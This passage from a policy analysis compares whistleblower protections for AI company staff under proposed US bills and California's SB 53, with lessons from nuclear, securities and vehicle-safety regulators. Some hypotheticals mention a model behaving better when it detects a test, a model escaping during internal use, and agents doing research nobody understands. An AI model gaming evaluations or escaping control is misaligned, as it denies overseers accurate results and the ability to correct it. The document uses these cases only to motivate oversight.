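In the withheld-test case, a large developer would break the law by omitting the bad result from its published report, as it would under the draft, and might also breach the bill's ban on knowingly conveying a false impression in that report. But a missing test result is not a critical safety incident, so the employee could not use the channel and would have to contact the Under Secretary or the Attorney General another way. A developer in the lowest tier might not violate the law, because the published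 report must include assessments made under a safety framework, and only large developers must have one.

The emergency power makes a bigger difference when a model is dangerous but its developer has broken no law. Suppose a company has published every test result and followed every rule, and an engineer then finds an easy way to make its model help with a biological weapon. The Secretary could suspend the model if the risk were imminent, which no official could have done under the June draft. This makes the engineer's information more useful to the government without giving the engineer any more protection. The reporting channel might not accept the report, because no incident has occurred, and most state whistleblower laws would not protect it.

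If the Secretary acted on the report, the company might discover who had sent it. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary would then have to give it "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for an informant's identity. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to restrict access to incident reports to staff who need them, but it does not reconcile this with the hearing rule. Even with the name removed, internal documents that only a few people had seen could identify the engineer.

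The bill also exempts IVOs' assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but not reports sent through the incident channel. FOIA's general exemptions for trade secrets and personal privacy would probably keep much of an employee's report secret, but the employee would have to trust officials to apply them.

### What the Under Secretary could do with a report

The Under Secretary would have no power to issue subpoenas, inspect a company's premises or question its staff. These limits would matter less if a tip concerned a very large developer. The Under Secretary could then order an extra assessment, for example after a critical safety incident, and demand the unredacted findings and supporting materials, so the tip could still lead to a serious investigation.

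The Under Secretary could ask a merely large developer for its annual audit report, but the company could redact it first. Developers in the lowest tier need no audit. The Attorney General could sue any of them for a violation and obtain documents through the lawsuit, but would first need some evidence. Documents from an employee would therefore matter most at the smaller developers, where officials would have the fewest other ways to obtain them.

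At a very large developer, an employee might do better to talk to the IVO. If the IVO concluded that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill attaches no such duty to a report from the public. But the IVO is a private auditor, which is not among the recipients that California's section 1102.5 recognises, so the employee would have the least protection when talking to it.

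Money would be another limit. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, while H.R. 9925 authorises no funding for the Under Secretary's office. The office could charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. If it were short of staff, it could easily neglect reports from the public, since reviewing them is optional.

The Under Secretary would also have little independence. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. The 2024 Senate bill would have required confirmation for the head of its review office. An Under Secretary who can be replaced by the Secretary at any time may hesitate to pursue a tip about a company that the administration favours.

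The Under Secretary might still be able to restore some protection by regulation. The bill requires minimum standards for safety frameworks, which must describe the company's internal governance, so a regulation could arguably require every framework to include an anonymous reporting channel and a promise not to retaliate. A large developer that broke the promise would be violating its framework and could owe up to $1 million a day, and its auditor would have a reason to check whether it had kept the promise. But an employee fired for reporting would not get their job back or receive damages. The sponsors' summary also describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", so a company might challenge such a regulation.

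### California's bundled law

SB 53 combines whistleblower protection with requirements that frontier developers publish safety information and report incidents. It protects employees who work on safety risks when they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague responsible for investigating the problem.

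The catastrophic-risk threshold leaves out many serious dangers, such as a model that could help someone kill 30 people. Sayidali and colleagues consider the danger standard for federal civil servants better suited to frontier AI because the risks are uncertain. An engineer may have good evidence that a model is dangerous without being able to estimate how many people it could harm.

SB 53 goes further than the federal proposals on internal reporting. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on the investigation. Developers must also tell their officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter, unless a report accuses them.

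SB 53, as published in the legal database Counsel Stack, also exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law and allows the state to pass them to the federal government. If H.R. 9925 became law and these provisions survived, a safety employee in California could report to the state attorney general, who could forward the report to the Under Secretary. This might be safer than using the federal channel directly.

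It is too early to judge from official figures how much employees use these rules. The law took effect in January 2026, and the attorney general's annual summaries of employee reports begin in 2027.

### Whether preemption would reach these protections

H.R. 9925 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets.

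SB 53's ban on retaliation probably falls outside all three areas. The federal bill defines transparency and incident reporting as disclosure and reporting "by a developer". An engineer who writes to the attorney general is not the developer, and a rule against firing the engineer does not require the company to disclose anything.

A company could still contest this in court. The bill preserves "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, but SB 53 does target them. The company could also argue that obligations "with respect to" incident reporting include protection for people who report incidents. It could point out that the sponsors named SB 53 without exempting its whistleblower rules. The duty to tell employees about the internal channel may be the most vulnerable to such a challenge, because the bill's definition of transparency includes disclosing risk procedures to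 any "other person".

California could reply that these are employment rules. It could also argue that SB 53 imposes no "new" obligations because it was already in force, but that argument would save the entire law, which the sponsors plainly did not intend. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence that exempts state whistleblower protections.

Even if SB 53's ban on retaliation survived preemption, it could protect fewer reports. The law covers employees who report breaches of its rules, and few such breaches would remain if California could no longer enforce the rules on transparency and incidents. In a 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S., a coalition warned that, after preemption, whistleblowers' concerns "would no longer be violations of a law".

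H.R. 9925 partly addresses this objection by creating similar federal duties, and California employees could still report breaches of those duties under section 1102.5. Employees in other states could be more affected. Bloomberg Government describes general anti-retaliation laws in various states that apply when the reported conduct violates other state laws. If federal duties replaced the AI safety rules of one of those states, an employee there could lose protection.

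SB 53's protection for reports of danger depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, not on the state's transparency duties. In the text on Counsel Stack, that definition is close to the one in H.R. 9925. Congress could therefore copy the Californian protection into the federal bill with little redrafting.

New York's general whistleblower law, not the RAISE Act, protects reports of danger, so preemption should not affect that protection. Illinois also has a general law that covers danger. But SB 315 contains the state's requirements that AI companies inform employees of their rights and let them report anonymously, so those requirements face the same uncertainty as California's. In all three states, the general law is less likely to be preempted than the AI-specific one because it is outside the regulatory scheme that Congress wants to replace.

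### Trahan's revision

The bill moved slowly after its introduction. In August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Trahan announced an updated version on November 19, releasing a summary and promising the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival bills and reports that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws. Obernolte, who had sought preemption from the start, was still in talks with Trahan but had not formally joined the new version.

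The change should remove most of the threat to SB 53's whistleblower rules. Hashim and colleagues do not mention whistleblower protection in the revised bill, and whether Trahan restored the dropped section is unconfirmed. Without that section, a safety researcher in San Francisco could rely on SB 53 when warning the Under Secretary about a catastrophic danger, but a colleague working remotely from Georgia would still depend on that state's much narrower law.

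## The late-2026 proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and two company drafts

On November 19, 2026, the day Trahan announced the revised FRONTIER Act, three other House members published the outline of a stricter bill, the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff followed two weeks later with the MONITOR Act. Either bill would let the government stop a dangerous model before release, so an insider's warning could achieve more than under most earlier proposals. It is unconfirmed whether either bill would protect the insider. OpenAI and Anthropic have also drafted federal frameworks for their industry. OpenAI's includes a whistleblower clause, but the clause relies on undefined terms.

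### What is known about the two bills

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They released it as a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

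The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Private auditors (IVOs) would assess the models, as under the FRONTIER Act. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions for regulation.

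The announcement of the SAFE outline, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not mention whistleblowers. Neither does the comparison of the bills by Hashim and colleagues. This is weak evidence that the bills lack a whistleblower clause, because a short summary could easily omit one. It is unconfirmed whether either bill has such a clause and, if so, whom it covers, what they may report and to whom, what remedy they would have, and when protection would start. SAFE's sponsors were still asking for comments in November, so they could add or change a clause before formally introducing the bill.

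Neither bill would preempt stronger state laws, so California's SB 53 and Labor Code section 1102.5 would still protect some insiders.

### New breaches to report

SAFE would create some duties that earlier proposals lacked. For example, an employee could report a company for running an untested model internally, which would be a violation under SAFE but not under S. 2938.

The bill would also let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or what goes into developing them, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

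Employees would be well placed to notice breaches of an oversight rule. Suppose a company has promised that a person will approve every experiment its AI agents propose. The logs might show an approval for every experiment, while the staff know that one engineer approves 300 a day without reading them.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An engineer's written warning could then become evidence in a lawsuit, which would give managers more reason to fix the problem it describes but also to discourage written warnings.

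### Whether an evaluator on site replaces the whistleblower

A government evaluator who runs a test knows the result and does not need an employee to reveal it. Government testing would therefore solve the simplest version of the withheld-test case, in which a developer leaves a bad result out of its submission. The evaluator could also report the result without fear that the developer would fire them.

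But evaluators can test only the models they know about, and they may not know which tests to run. An engineer might know that the company gave the evaluators a version with extra safeguards and lets its own researchers use one without them. Another might have noticed that the model behaves better when it detects a test. Evaluators would still need employees to tell them such things, but might be able to check a tip within days. An evaluator working in the same building would also be an obvious contact for employees who, as Saunders complained, do not know whom in government to tell.

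An on-site evaluator would make some reports unnecessary and could receive others. Whether the law protects those reports would depend partly on who employs the evaluator. A SAFE evaluator would work for the government, so a California employee who told the evaluator about a violation would probably be reporting to a government agency, as section 1102.5 requires. Under MONITOR, the assessor would work for a private organisation, which that section does not recognise as a recipient.

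The evaluators might also need protection. If SAFE's evaluators were federal employees and a supervisor told them to soften a finding, the Whistleblower Protection Act would protect them for disclosing wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger. An IVO's staff would have no such federal protection unless MONITOR provides it or Congress passes Grassley's bill. That bill might not stop retaliation by the developer.

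Employees can easily approach an evaluator who works in the company's building, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants, but colleagues may notice who stops by. Regular interviews with many employees would reduce this problem because no single conversation would stand out. Employees would still need a way to reach the regulator outside the office.

### The two test cases under each bill

In a harder version of the withheld-test case, the developer's own researchers find that a model gives effective help with biological weapons, but the evaluators' tests miss it. If SAFE's rules required the developer to share its internal results, withholding this finding would be a violation, and section 1102.5 would protect a California employee who reported the violation. The evaluators could then repeat the researchers' test.

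Under MONITOR, the developer might leave the result out of its application for approval. An employee who spoke up during the review could prevent the approval. A report made after approval would help only if the regulator could withdraw the approval, and by then the model might already be public. The developer would therefore have most reason to intimidate its staff in the weeks before the decision. If it had knowingly lied in the application, the employee might be protected even in states that protect only people who report crimes.

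An engineer might instead find an easy way around the model's safeguards when the developer has disclosed everything and broken no rule. SAFE's binding standards would make such cases rarer, because releasing a model that fails a standard would be illegal. Even if the standards did not cover the discovery, the Commerce Secretary could block the release. MONITOR's regulator could presumably refuse approval for the same reason.

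Both bills would therefore let officials act on a report of a danger that breaks no law. Unless the bills also protect the person who made the report, that person would still depend on state law for protection.

The bills differ more on dangers that arise before release. Suppose an engineer thinks a model may escape while the company is using it for research. Under SAFE, evaluators should already be testing that model, but MONITOR's approval requirement would apply only when the company wanted to release it.

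### The 18-month wait

Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If Congress enacted the bill on March 1, 2027, those measures would begin around September 1, 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, though Jacobs said that power was for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

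During the wait, the Secretary could halt a dangerous model but would probably have no evaluators inside the companies to identify one, so reports from employees would be especially valuable. Most state laws would protect these employees poorly, because many of the reports would concern conduct that SAFE had not yet made illegal. It is unconfirmed whether the draft would protect whistleblowers during this period. Congress would not need to delay such protection, because a ban on retaliation does not depend on evaluators or technical standards, and the Labor Department already handles retaliation complaints under other laws.

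Frontier developers may have outside auditors before any of these bills takes effect. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on superintelligence, has given developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Employees who want to confide in those auditors may face the same uncertainty as they would with IVOs.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, includes whistleblower protection among seven minimum requirements for a federal law. Employees could raise "credible concerns" of four kinds: violations of law, critical safety incidents, safety failures and "severe risks". They could take these concerns to regulators, the company's leaders or "other appropriate authorities", and the company could not retaliate.

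As written, OpenAI's clause is broader than section 113 of the Great American AI Act, which clearly protects only reports of violations. The clause would cover an employee who knows about a withheld test and, if the risk counts as severe, one who reports a danger that breaks no law.

OpenAI's clause is only one sentence long and leaves out most of what a dismissed employee would need. It does not mention contractors or former employees, back pay, the burden of proof or a place to file a complaint. Sayidali and colleagues propose judging AI bills by whether they address the specific ways the AI industry keeps insiders quiet. OpenAI's clause does poorly on that test because it does not restrict nondisclosure agreements or threats to employees' equity, both of which OpenAI used to pressure departing staff until 2024.

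Another item on OpenAI's list would require companies to adopt "insider-threat protections" for the weights of unreleased models. This could make reporting harder, because software that looks for spies copying files might also flag an employee collecting evidence for a regulator. Congress could require both insider-threat and whistleblower protections, but it would have to specify which documents a whistleblower may take.

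CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block their release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. An employee's tip could still influence CAISI's findings, which the developer would have to publish with its response. A tip could also reveal that the developer had deliberately slowed the evaluation until the deadline passed.

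OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws, including SB 53, and then preempt state rules on the same frontier safety risks. OpenAI refers to "employees" in general, but if Congress copied SB 53's coverage, the whistleblower protections could apply only to staff who work on critical safety risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

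### Protection that depends on "severe risk"

The most detailed criticism of OpenAI's clause comes from Khan (2026), in a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The markup, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's blueprint of the same title provision by provision. It does not address Anthropic's draft bill, which became public four months later.

Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts of the blueprint to legislate, because Congress can copy from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Dodd-Frank Act (a 2010 financial reform law) and SB 53. The problem is that the blueprint is vague about what conduct employees may report. OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term. Khan argues that none of the four categories in the whistleblower clause is precise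 enough for a retaliation case.

The problem would be worst for the newest kinds of danger. Suppose an engineer warns CAISI that AI agents now do most of a company's research and that no one understands the changes they make. The company fires the engineer and argues in court that the warning raised an ordinary engineering concern. OpenAI names loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up its own development) as risks to evaluate, but Khan points out that neither has an accepted measure. A judge might settle the meaning of "severe risk" two years after the engineer had to decide whether to speak.

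Khan's criticism goes too far in one respect, because "violations of law" needs no special definition. The clause would clearly protect a report that a company had hidden a legally required test result. An undefined standard can also work once courts have interpreted it, as they have with "substantial and specific danger", but they would have no such precedents for "severe risk".

A precise definition could also be too narrow, like SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. The simplest solution would be to replace "severe risk" with the civil servants' standard and protect anyone who reasonably believes the danger meets it.

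Congress might instead ask CAISI to write the definition, but that could take years. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, the government still had not settled which incidents counted. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with developers and others. If the definition of "severe risk" relied on those measures, AI companies would help decide which warnings their own employees could safely give.

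Khan also worries that preemption could take effect before the federal system is ready. California employees might then lose SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger and get instead a federal right whose scope was still unsettled.

An employee might also hesitate to contact CAISI because the report could reach someone who used to work at the employee's company and hopes to return. OpenAI proposes temporary government postings for experienced AI researchers, and Khan notes that the blueprint includes no recusal rules or cooling-off periods.

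### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Neither *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) nor *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions a whistleblower clause. Whether the draft contains one is unconfirmed.

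The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed the tests, according to Khan.

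An insider's evidence would be very valuable under the October draft, because the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. But the department might need the insider's documents or testimony to persuade the judge, and the company would probably be able to challenge both. An insider who had hoped to remain anonymous could become a witness against their employer.

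The engineer could instead tell an outside evaluator. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, so a convincing warning could reach the government quickly. But they could certify themselves, according to Hashim, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who wanted to be hired again would have a reason to play down the engineer's warning. The FRONTIER Act would let an official punish an evaluator by revoking its licence, but here evaluators would not need one.

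Anthropic's draft would also preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. As with the original FRONTIER Act, a company could argue that this preemption affects SB 53's whistleblower rules. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

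## How nuclear, securities and vehicle safety regulators use insider reports

Congress has not passed any of these AI proposals, so evidence on how regulators work with insiders must come from other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigates workers' safety concerns and can penalise companies for retaliation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, can also pay people whose information leads to large penalties.

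### Nuclear power: one worker, two agencies

Suppose a nuclear plant fires an engineer who reported a falsified valve test. Under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, the engineer has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order the plant to reinstate them with back pay. If the department has not reached a final decision within a year, the engineer can sue in federal court.

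The NRC deals with the valve. It can also investigate the engineer's dismissal, because its rules forbid nuclear companies from retaliating. It can fine the company or act against its licence, but it cannot give the engineer the job back.

Section 211 requires the Labor Department to notify the NRC when it receives a retaliation complaint. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because the complaint is pending, and it may not consider a Labor Department ruling against the engineer when deciding whether the hazard exists. This is sensible because the engineer could be right about the valve even if the dismissal was not retaliation. Neither Grassley's bill nor the Great American AI Act has equivalent rules.

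When the Labor Department finds retaliation, the NRC may write to the company to ask how it will keep other workers from being afraid to speak up. If the case is already well known, the NRC can make the letter public so that workers know it is paying attention. The NRC sent no such letters in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*.

### What the NRC receives

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. An allegation can contain several concerns. The NRC substantiated 18% of concerns about reactors and 39% of those about companies that handle nuclear materials, although some of the materials cases were still open. The five-year averages were higher, at about 22% and 47%.

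The remaining concerns may still have been true. At the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, for example, someone reported anonymously that workers were afraid to raise concerns, but the report was too vague for the NRC to evaluate. Investigators may have no way to ask an anonymous worker for details.

The NRC defines an allegation as a claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in the activities it regulates, so a worker can report an inadequate safety measure without identifying a broken rule. An AI office with the same definition could accept reports of dangers that break no law. Section 211's protection from retaliation is narrower, because its clearest provisions concern alleged violations of nuclear law. This limit matters less in the nuclear industry than it would in AI, because detailed rules and licence conditions already cover most of what a plant does.

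Retaliation, which the NRC calls discrimination, was the largest category of concern in 2024. Only 41% of the retaliation complaints about reactors included the basic facts needed for an investigation, such as evidence that the manager responsible knew about the worker's report. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the 2024 retaliation complaints, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Among closed complaints that had the basic facts, 83% ended because the worker withdrew after the NRC had offered mediation or an investigation.

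Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 serious enforcement actions by the NRC in 2025. That total covers violations of every kind, so it does not measure how often the NRC penalises retaliation. A worker seeking reinstatement would be unwise to rely on the NRC alone.

The NRC has handed authority over some radioactive materials to 39 states. It forwards reports about companies in those states to the state regulator and withholds the worker's name if the worker wants to stay anonymous. In 2024, reviewers examined how 13 states had handled 85 reports, including some forwarded by the NRC, and concluded that the states had responded promptly and appropriately. A federal AI office could have a similar arrangement with California, which already allows its officials to pass employees' reports to the federal government.

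### How inspectors use the reports

The NRC also looks for unusual numbers of allegations, which may mean workers no longer trust their managers. At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, allegations from workers and anonymous sources rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. One inspection team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and found that staff felt free to raise concerns. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in operations and found that senior managers had created an environment in which most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own chain of command.

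The NRC received six complaints of retaliation at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in 2024 and closed them all without substantiating any. A third of the workers who complained had decided not to pursue their cases. But the NRC confirmed that operators were afraid to speak up. A regulator can therefore learn something important from a group of complaints even if no worker proves their own case. An AI auditor could easily miss this kind of fear by interviewing the safety researchers but not the engineers who run the models.

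A rise in allegations can also be a false alarm. At Quad Cities, allegations rose from 3 to 11, but inspectors interviewed 179 people and concluded that workers were comfortable raising concerns. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* shows that allegations about Saint Lucie from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025, which could mean that managers had improved or that workers had given up. Improvement is more likely, because NRC inspectors had found no new problems there in March 2025. The NRC could find this out only because it can send people into the plant to ask, a power the Under Secretary in the original FRONTIER Act would not have.

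The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at operating plants, where workers can raise concerns in person and inspectors can check the equipment themselves. If an inspector suspects a deliberate violation, the NRC records it as an allegation and investigates. The NRC does not usually record routine conversations between plant managers and resident inspectors as allegations, so the allegation figures understate what it learns on site.

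Nuclear plants with resident inspectors still need reports from workers. Workers at the Saint Lucie plant sent 20 allegations in a year even though it has resident inspectors. This suggests that AI company employees would also need a separate reporting channel if the SAFE AI Act placed evaluators inside their companies.

The NRC does not publish allegation figures for most small companies, because an employer with few staff could work out who had complained. An AI company could do the same with the team that tests its models for biological weapons risks, which might have only ten people. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies publish anonymised data on the cases they receive, their outcomes and how long they take. For AI, the agency might have to combine the figures for several companies.

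### Securities: awards for information

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress passed the act in response to the 2008 financial crisis, just as it had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the fraud at Enron.

To qualify for an award, someone must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in sanctions. The award is 10–30% of the money collected. The SEC pays awards from a fund financed by sanctions on violators. The fund held about $319 million at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

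The SEC must keep information that could identify a whistleblower confidential, with exceptions such as disclosure to a defendant in some legal proceedings. People can also report anonymously, but they need a lawyer if they want an award.

The SEC can increase an award if the whistleblower helped its staff or used the company's internal reporting system first. It can reduce an award if the whistleblower took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. In the 2025 fiscal year, it reduced eight awards because of delay. Since 2020, it has presumed that a whistleblower should receive the full 30% if that would be no more than $5 million and there are no grounds for reducing the award.

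| Fiscal year | People who received awards | Total awarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 68 | about $600 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 48 | over $60 million |
| 2026 | 65 | over $158 million |

*SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024, and *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) gives those for 2026. The totals vary so much because a few large cases dominate them. Partway through the 2026 fiscal year, three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded by then, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size*. Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, thinks the SEC has become stingier with awards but still strongly supports the programme.

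Awards also depend on how actively the SEC enforces the law. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in the 2026 fiscal year and the money it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion. Awards usually come some years after sanctions, so the decline may reduce future awards. Employees considering a report cannot know how willing the SEC will be to bring cases when their information is ready to use.

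The promise of money also attracts many weak reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, about 12,000 of them from two people. That year it denied awards to 275 people and permanently barred five from the programme, which it can do to people who repeatedly make frivolous claims. An AI office that offered awards might get fewer tips, because the industry is much smaller, but it would need staff to sort them. The public channel in the FRONTIER Act would be a poor basis for an award programme, because officials could legally ignore it.

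Good informants can save the SEC a lot of work. In a 2025 case, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to investigators, identified witnesses and documents, and helped prepare subpoenas. An AI engineer could do something similar by telling officials which test logs to request. The SEC granted that whistleblower an award but paid nothing at the time, because it had not yet collected any money from the violator.

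### Agreements that silence employees

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An agreement can break the rule even if it has not stopped anyone from reporting. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had told witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss them without its lawyers' permission, although the SEC knew of no employee who had stayed silent as a result.

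Unlike the waiver ban in Grassley's bill, Rule 21F-17 discourages companies from writing such agreements and lets the SEC act before anyone suffers retaliation.

The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees give up their right to whistleblower awards. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to waive these awards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

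However, the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. An employee who wanted to tell CAISI about a bad result on a biological weapons test could not use it unless the same facts suggested that the company had misled investors. To give AI employees similar protection, Congress would have to forbid agreements that impede reports to an AI regulator and let some agency penalise companies that use them. The Labor Department could enforce the ban, although an AI regulator would probably see more of the agreements during its inspections.

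### *Digital Realty v. Somers*

Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, a property company. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, he reported possible securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC, and the company then fired him.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports, but Somers missed its 180-day deadline for filing a complaint with the Labor Department and sued under Dodd-Frank instead. He argued that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation covered reports made to a manager because it extends to disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects. But Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information "to the Commission", meaning the SEC.

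In February 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously held that Somers was not a whistleblower under this definition, so Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation did not protect him. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) notes that the Court repeatedly said the stronger protection was meant to encourage people to report to the SEC. The SEC's own rule had also protected people who reported internally, but an agency cannot change a definition that Congress has made clear.

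The decision took away several advantages from internal reporters. Covington's *In Digital Realty the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018) compares Dodd-Frank with Sarbanes-Oxley. Under Dodd-Frank, a whistleblower can go straight to federal court, has at least six years to sue and can win double back pay. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the worker must first complain to the Labor Department and back pay is not doubled, although other damages are available.

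The result depends on when the worker reports to the SEC. Suppose an accountant tells a manager about a fraud on Monday, the company fires them on Wednesday, and they write to the SEC on Friday. They have only the weaker remedy. If they had written to the SEC before the company fired them, Dodd-Frank would protect them even if the company fired them purely for what they told the manager.

This is a serious problem because many people report to their employer first. The Court had data showing that about 80% of those who received SEC awards in 2016 had reported internally before they went to the SEC. That figure excludes people who reported only internally, so the share among all workers who find a violation could be higher.

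The decision also gives cautious employees a reason to contact the government before their manager, and the company may then lose its chance to fix a problem early. If an AI company is about to release a dangerous model, telling the right manager could be the fastest way to stop the release, so a law should not penalise an employee for telling the manager first.

Congress can protect employees who report only internally even when it makes whistleblower protection part of a regulator's powers. Since 1992, section 211 has expressly protected nuclear workers who report an alleged violation only to their employer. Grassley's AI bill also covers internal reports. Dodd-Frank made the mistake of defining a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC, and drafters who want employees to report to a new AI office could easily repeat it.

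### Vehicle safety: nine years to write the rules

In December 2015, Congress passed the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act, which lets the Transportation Department pay car industry insiders. NHTSA, which is part of the department, had 18 months, until June 2017, to write regulations (Morgan Lewis, *NHTSA Promulgates Final Rule on Whistleblower Program*, 2025). It proposed them in April 2023 and published the final rule in December 2024, seven and a half years late.

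NHTSA's whistleblower rule took effect on January 16, 2025, but four days later the new Trump administration ordered a review of recent regulations. Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025) reports that NHTSA then put off enforcing the rule until March 20.

Public consultation caused little of the delay. More than seven of the nine years had passed before NHTSA published a proposal. It received only 14 comments and adopted the proposal almost unchanged, with clarifications such as that a deadline falling on a weekend would move to the next business day.

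The programme operated in the meantime without final rules. In 2021 NHTSA paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer whose information about engine defects had led to penalties against Hyundai and Kia. But most employees would want to know how to apply, who was eligible and which payments would count before taking the risk of reporting their employer.

The delay in NHTSA's reward rules did not hold up protection from retaliation, because a separate 2012 law already let car industry workers complain to the Labor Department. This supports starting any ban on retaliation in the SAFE AI Act immediately instead of after 18 months, especially as a new AI office could also miss its deadlines.

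The vehicle programme's terms are similar to the SEC's. Current and former employees and contractors can receive 10–30% of sanctions above $1 million, according to Covington's *NHTSA Publishes Whistleblower Program Final Rule* (2024). The U.S. Code covers information about vehicle defects as well as violations of safety standards or reporting rules, if the problem is likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. Covering defects is useful for insiders because a car can be dangerous even if it meets every technical standard.

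The award still depends on a penalty. If an engineer reports a dangerous defect and the manufacturer promptly recalls the cars, the public is protected, but there may be no violation to fine and so no award. The same information could earn the engineer millions if the manufacturer had hidden the defect for two years.

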